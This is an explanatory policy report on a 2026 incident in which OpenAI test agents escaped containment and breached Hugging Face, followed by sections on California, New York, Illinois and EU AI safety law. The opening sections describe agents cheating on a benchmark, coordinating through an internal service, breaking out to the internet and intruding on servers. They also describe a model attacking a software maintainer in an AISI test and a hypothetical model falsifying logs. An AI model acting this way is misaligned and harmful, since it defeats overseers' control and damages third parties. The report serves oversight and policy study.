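Rules for a few large companies can still provide time to prepare if their models are the first to reach a dangerous ability. Glasswing relied on that assumption, since its members needed only a few months' head start to repair the most important software. Because the time helps only if people use it, the proposal also calls for replacing outdated software in critical infrastructure and screening synthetic DNA orders, which would help against any model, no matter who built it.

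## The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's internal safety checks

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. Anthropic's choices about Claude Mythos Preview concerned who should get a finished model, but the harm at OpenAI came from an internal test, so a rule about releases would not have prevented it.

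### How a test became an attack

In the test, called ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off safeguards used in its public products. It ran many copies of the models as agents, which work through a task step by step without a person directing them. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another.

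OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for the answers elsewhere. They turned an internal software service into a message board, where they shared what they found and divided up the work. They then used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

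Between 10 and 13 July, agents used leaked login details and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical".

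### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

- 26 May: Agents get onto the internet during training. Around this time an internal team sees an agent using the message board and going online.
- 27 June: A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents are using the message board. The on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- 5 July: After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of the service, and shuts it down.
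- 7 July: Cyber tests resume on a rebuilt service. Agents are back on the internet a day later.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion.
- 19 July: An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' activity.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects the activity with Hugging Face's intrusion and informs the company.
- 21 July: OpenAI makes its role public.
- 25 July: OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model.
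- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report.

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because responders already knew that agents were using the service to communicate and move through the network. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. So the company had the information it needed, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not receive it.

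Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It suspected an AI agent but did not learn whose agent it was until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI's alert was real but came three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

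OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of making the connection, but outsiders wanted far more detail. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August report provided much of the detail he wanted. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own study of the models' behaviour on the same day.

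### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires the monitors for training and tests in which models use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models involved. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

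The company also tightened the isolation of its test environments and began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. No regulator had ordered any of this, and OpenAI said it delayed research at significant cost.

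OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. A fast alert also helps only if the people who receive it act, and on 27 June they let the run continue.

### What employees had warned about

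Two OpenAI employees had told top executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. The New York Times, which saw the emails, reported this in a story that Business Standard ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Outside security researchers also told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded flaws they reported.

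An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers submit. He accepted that it needed to improve faster. 杨 (2026) reports his reply in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times story. According to the summary, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge.

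OpenAI's own report supports the substance of the warning by confirming that the monitors were not running on these tests. It does not establish why executives declined to act.

Five people told Reuters that employees had also raised a different security concern with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

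### Which promise applied

OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards before deployment for models rated High, and during development for models rated Critical. OpenAI was testing the research model, not deploying it, so the commitment for High models did not clearly apply. The commitment for Critical models would have applied if the research model had reached that level.

Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. The agents came close to this, though nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, according to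 Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. A sceptic could answer that the agents pooled an enormous amount of computation and started from passwords others had leaked, so no single agent met the definition.

In July OpenAI said its internal safety bodies would review the incident under the framework after the investigation was complete. Its August post used the term "cyber-critical" only for its upcoming Astra models, which it said "may have" such capabilities. If the research model was also Critical, OpenAI broke its promise, because it had left important safeguards off. If the model was only High, OpenAI may have kept its promise and still attacked another company, which would mean the framework had a serious gap.

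This gap is hard to close because a developer learns whether a model is Critical by testing it, and these tests work best with the safeguards off. The riskiest test can therefore take place before the protections for Critical models apply. A stricter framework would treat a new model as Critical until tests showed otherwise, at least when deciding how to contain it.

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have checked its containment. System cards and governments' voluntary testing focus on models headed for release, so both can miss a prototype. AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it could sustain long cyber operations, but this did not show that OpenAI's containment was failing. Before July, only employees could have raised the alarm. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. The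 researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

### A government test that also went wrong

AISI had a similar failure in July 2026, in a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had left the internet connection on and the cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

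AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked at least as often as before, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A law that made developers monitor their own tests would have covered OpenAI's run but not this one, because a government body was in charge. It would also not cover a university or an independent evaluator that ran the same test. To cover them all, the duty would have to apply to anyone who runs a highly capable model with its safeguards off. Anthropic had some responsibility because it trained the model, but it did not control the internet connection.

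The episode also complicates the case for outside inspection. Each additional tester can catch problems the developer missed, but also adds another place where a model can escape. Still, AISI investigated its own failure and published its findings, which voluntary commitments may not require a developer to do.

### Two lawsuits in California

The first suit came on 29 September, the day Trump and the company leaders signed their accord. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer access and fraud statutes. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers.

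To sue under this law, a private plaintiff such as LASST must first show that it lost money or property. LASST argues that it did, because responding to the incident diverted its staff and resources. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under this law, even if they win.

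California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of strict control and constant oversight. A company's voluntary promises can therefore be used against it in court. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

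The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. It asks for an injunction and civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend largely on how the court counts violations.

SB 53 could matter to the case even though it is not one of the two statutes on the complaint's title page. The Unfair Competition Law treats a practice that breaks another law as unlawful, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A breach of OpenAI's framework could therefore also be a breach of state law. Whether OpenAI breached its framework depends on whether the research model was Critical.

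OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It argues that "every major AI lab" faces the same problem (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The escapes at other companies support this argument, but they could equally be a reason to sue more companies. In early December the state's case was less than three weeks old, and a defendant in California has 30 days from service of the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due.

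### When common practice becomes a legal standard

Neither LASST nor the state relies mainly on negligence, the usual claim when carelessness causes harm. To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful person or company would have, and thereby caused the harm. No law needs to define that standard in advance. Courts can use published safety frameworks and system cards as evidence of common practice in the industry, and California courts can also let a jury consider a company's own safety rules.

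Common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios that could have picked up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied such radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In a hypothetical example, monitoring a test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $200 million intrusion from 2% to 1%. The monitoring prevents $2 million of expected loss, so leaving it out is negligent. A victim of the July attack could point out that OpenAI already had the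 monitors and used them elsewhere.

OpenAI's new rules could set the standard of care for the next case. California's evidence code bars a plaintiff from proving a company's negligence in an event by citing precautions the company took afterward. That rule would not protect a different company that ignored what OpenAI had published and then had a similar escape in 2027. But if a company's promises can become evidence against it, its lawyers have a reason to write "may", as xAI did in its framework, where its engineers would write "will".

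A victim's case could still fail. Negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near a gas leak, and much of the harm from a cyberattack is also financial. Hacking laws usually require that someone acted knowingly, as the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's staff knew what was happening or deliberately avoided finding out. A 2025 California law bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

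Hugging Face, the best-placed plaintiff, may also prefer not to sue. It worked with OpenAI on the investigation, joined OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders and asked for computing power.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal emails that no voluntary commitment would have made public, and a judge can order the company to change its practices. But lawsuits are slow. California cities and counties sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000 and settled the case for $305 million in 2019. The state filed its complaint four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had begun to restart some of its research in August.

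## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent harm from AI instead of relying only on lawsuits after the fact. Companies training very large models would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The companies would also have had to be able to turn those models off. The bill would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models and put duties on firms that rent out computing power for training. CSIS notes that the negotiators of the EU's AI Act never considered going that far.

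The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he objected to the bill's method. He thought that because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while a smaller, specialised model did as much damage. He also objected that it held large models to strict standards even in their most basic uses. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of what models can do, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

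He then commissioned a report from AI experts. Published in June 2025, it recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and outside testing. In July Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report's advice, which he summed up as "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

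The July version of SB 53 required large developers to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 does not address Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, the earlier bill he vetoed. It still selects models by the computation used in training, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, regardless of where customers use them. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of the companies they cover.

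### Who is covered, and which harms count

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

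Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies meet the definition. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By that count, the heavier duties would apply only to xAI and OpenAI, but Anthropic also published a framework to comply with the law. Around fifteen more models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the EU's strictest duties already apply.

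The legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, so it required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change them. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. An earlier draft would also have required the attorney general to propose ways to deal with smaller developers that might create catastrophic risk. That would have addressed Newsom's concern about small models better than the final text does.

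A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
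- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### How a company's plan becomes a legal duty

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models used only internally. The state does not approve the framework or prescribe what the company must decide on any of these subjects.

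The law's force comes from requiring a company to "comply with" the framework it has written. Suppose a company promises in its framework to allow three weeks of outside testing before it releases a model with dangerous biological abilities. Before 2026, if the company skipped the testing, the public could do little except complain. Now the attorney general can sue the company even if the model never harms anyone. If the company promises only to "consider" outside testing, the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce, so the change from "will" to "may" in xAI's framework matters more than it did when the document was voluntary.

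A large frontier developer may still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul commitments already called for companies to explain such changes. xAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless made several in 2025 without explaining them, which would now be illegal for a large frontier developer.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a departure from its framework. Only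 the attorney general can bring the case.

### Incident reports and protected employees

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

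Few events qualify as critical safety incidents under SB 53. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

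Most intrusions that end in stolen data therefore fall outside the definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which Wiener called a mistake. The category for deceptive models comes closest to covering it, but a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that agents searching for test answers did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

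The whistleblower rules could reveal problems that the incident reports miss. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly and report to their directors quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

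The weakness of SB 53's new whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. The new protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists or independent evaluators.

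### A year at an invented developer

Tamarack, an invented company, has $3 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In January it publishes its framework, which nobody in the state government has to read first. In the framework, Tamarack promises three weeks of outside testing before it releases any model that crosses its biological threshold.

Tamarack releases a model above that threshold in April. By then it must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes its risk assessments and their results, and states how much outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. But a rival is about to launch, so Tamarack cuts the outside testing to one week, which breaks its framework. If it also claims in the report that the testing went as planned, it has made a false statement, and a court could impose up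 to $2 million if it counted two violations.

In July Tamarack rewrites the promise so that outside testing will last three weeks "where practicable". It has 30 days to publish the new wording and its reasons. SB 53 doesn't set a standard for what counts as a good reason, so Tamarack could write that competitors test for less time. The text also doesn't appear to require publication before the company acts on a change. Tamarack could perhaps loosen the rule one day, release a model the next and publish its reasons four weeks later, although the transparency report for that model would have to summarise the steps it took under the framework.

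In October, Tamarack's engineers discover that a model working on an internal project has been falsifying logs to hide preparations for a large cyberattack. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this. If the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, the company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the model is already interfering with hospital equipment and patients could die, the company has 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond. An engineer on the monitoring team who believes that managers are hiding the incident can report this to the attorney general.

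SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the April release or require Tamarack to withdraw the model. The attorney general could seek a penalty afterwards, but only if someone found out about the missing two weeks.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text copies most of California's definitions and duties, often word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

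| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the text the state Senate passed |
| Deadline if life is in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
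| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York's most important addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers pay for the office. It can write regulations to implement the whole act and consider further reporting requirements, so the law could become stricter without another vote. California's emergency office can make rules only about accepting federal reporting standards in place of the state's own.

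They must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. Unlike a safety licensing law, the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement on safety. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the bill its Senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), a large developer must each year hire an auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must see the unredacted documents, report whether the company has substantially complied, and describe any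 material departures. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

CSIS says Illinois's usual deadline for incident reports is 15 days, but the Senate's text sets it at 72 hours. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) confirms the penalties and the 2028 start for audits. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's anonymous channel with monthly updates as an improvement on California's law, although SB 53 already requires the same.

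An auditor with access to internal records would probably notice two missing weeks of testing, the problem in Tamarack's April release. But the audits don't address a weak framework, because auditors will check each company against its own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out. Certification in the chemical industry ran into a similar problem.

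### Enforcement in the first year

The first prominent accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signatories, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. According to the group, the framework required safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

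OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It conceded to Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

That reply may be correct about what OpenAI originally meant. But OpenAI resolved an ambiguity in its own favour in the safety report that accompanied the release, and the Midas Project argued that it should have done so beforehand. Under SB 53, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework with reasons if the report materially changed the old rule, but owed no justification if the report only explained it. The law doesn't assign any agency to decide what a framework means, so the question stays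 open unless the attorney general takes it to court. His office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

The group made a second allegation in September, over OpenAI's Astra models. It said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint may be easier to judge because it depends less on interpreting technical terms and more on whether a document exists.

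Attorney General Rob Bonta focused on the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department was also monitoring compliance with state law across the industry, and Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes him as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation led to the November lawsuit, which relies mainly on laws older than SB 53.

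Little is public about the incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services has until January 2027 to produce its first summary, which will combine the reports and omit the companies' names. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due on the same schedule. Until then, a low number of public cases could mean that companies have had few incidents, that few incidents meet the definition, or that companies have failed to report them.

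### Which promises the law can reach

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so its lawyers have reason to keep that document narrow. Before the law took effect, Anthropic separated its binding commitments from its voluntary ones. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that this document was for compliance with SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", even where the policy went further than the law.

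This arrangement may encourage companies to set ambitious goals, since missing one does not expose them to a lawsuit. It also shows the public which promises Anthropic regards as legally binding. But the law may not cover the best-known promises. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Less than two months after the law took effect, the company openly removed its promise to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53's duty to follow a framework gave the attorney general no obvious way to hold it to that promise.

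Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be entirely separate from its obligations under SB 53. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that the policy qualifies. The law's ban on misleading statements also applies to everything a frontier developer publishes about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, even if violating the policy itself was lawful.

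OpenAI's legal duties are harder to separate from its wider promises. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about its Preparedness Framework, where it had made its voluntary promises since before SB 53 existed. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was unclear and disputed what it required. The company's other public commitments, such as those made at the White House and in Seoul, are outside the framework, but the ban on misleading statements can still apply to what OpenAI says about them.

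### Whether the duty is worth much

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it, and can change the plan as needed. Each specific promise therefore adds legal risk, so a careful company is more exposed than a careless one that complies by promising very little. This may discourage the detailed thresholds that reviewers of the frameworks had asked for.

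The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can face one. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under an hour. If releasing a model a few weeks early is worth tens of millions of dollars, a single fine will not deter a company from doing so, even if it is certain to be caught. Fines for several violations could add up, and New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat offences, but these sums are still small relative to the revenue of any company the laws cover.

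Supporters of the law can reply that its main purpose is to create a dated public record of what each company promised, when it changed the promise and why, not to impose fines. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years, so investigators can ask for it. Employees who know the record is false have some protection if they speak up. A proven violation could cost a company far more than $1 million if customers, investors or other plaintiffs used it in lawsuits.

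The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this reply some support. Within days of the release, outsiders compared a published framework with a published safety report and identified a possible breach. But OpenAI had published both kinds of document before any law required it, so the evidence can't be credited to SB 53. The law added the possibility of a penalty, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of the text as a legal matter.

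The record is most useful against a company that breaks specific promises, and much less useful when the promises are vague from the start. California's officials cannot order a company to write better ones. Publicity might shame it into doing so, but Mistral and Zhipu went more than a year past the Seoul deadline without publishing any framework.

### Why the modest bills passed

CSIS found that modest bills passed while stronger ones failed, and the drafting history shows which provisions disappeared. No later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred companies from deploying models whose risk was too high, but the state removed that ban, along with mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final SB 53 became the benchmark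 and bills in other states moved towards it.

In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore extended the leading companies' practice to all large frontier developers and made it harder to drop.

The pattern CSIS describes is based on a handful of bills, and industry opposition was not the only reason for the failures. Newsom gave reasons for his veto that were unrelated to companies' costs, although he later signed a law with the same computing threshold. Illinois was also an exception to the pattern, because it kept compulsory audits after California and New York had dropped them.

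After the attack on Hugging Face, fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

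On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later his office announced next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would change the first of the four answers for California, since companies would no longer decide alone what their frameworks must achieve. Federal preemption could still override both these standards and SB 53.

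## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union already imposes safety duties of the kind California is considering, and its regulator can order a company to take a model off the market. Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company has four further duties.

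The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU, either because so many people use the models or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The US state laws are narrower, since they define risk by casualties and dollar losses. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law.

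### How a model comes under the strictest rules

*Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of that part of the Act, lists two ways a model can enter this category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Alternatively, the Commission, the EU's executive, may decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

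Governor Newsom objected that a computation threshold overlooks dangerous small models. The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses this, because the Commission can bring a small general-purpose model under the rules if it rivals the most advanced ones. The power does not extend to a program built only to design viruses, because such a program is not a general-purpose model.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model is less capable than the computation suggests, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the company. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. Companies that release a model's weights openly have the same duties as other companies once the model poses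 systemic risk.

The duties themselves take up only a few lines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the text. A company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay";
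- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

### What signing the code changes

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks are too high. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turned the four duties into ten more detailed commitments in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote the chapter over several drafts, with comments from companies, campaign groups and independent experts.

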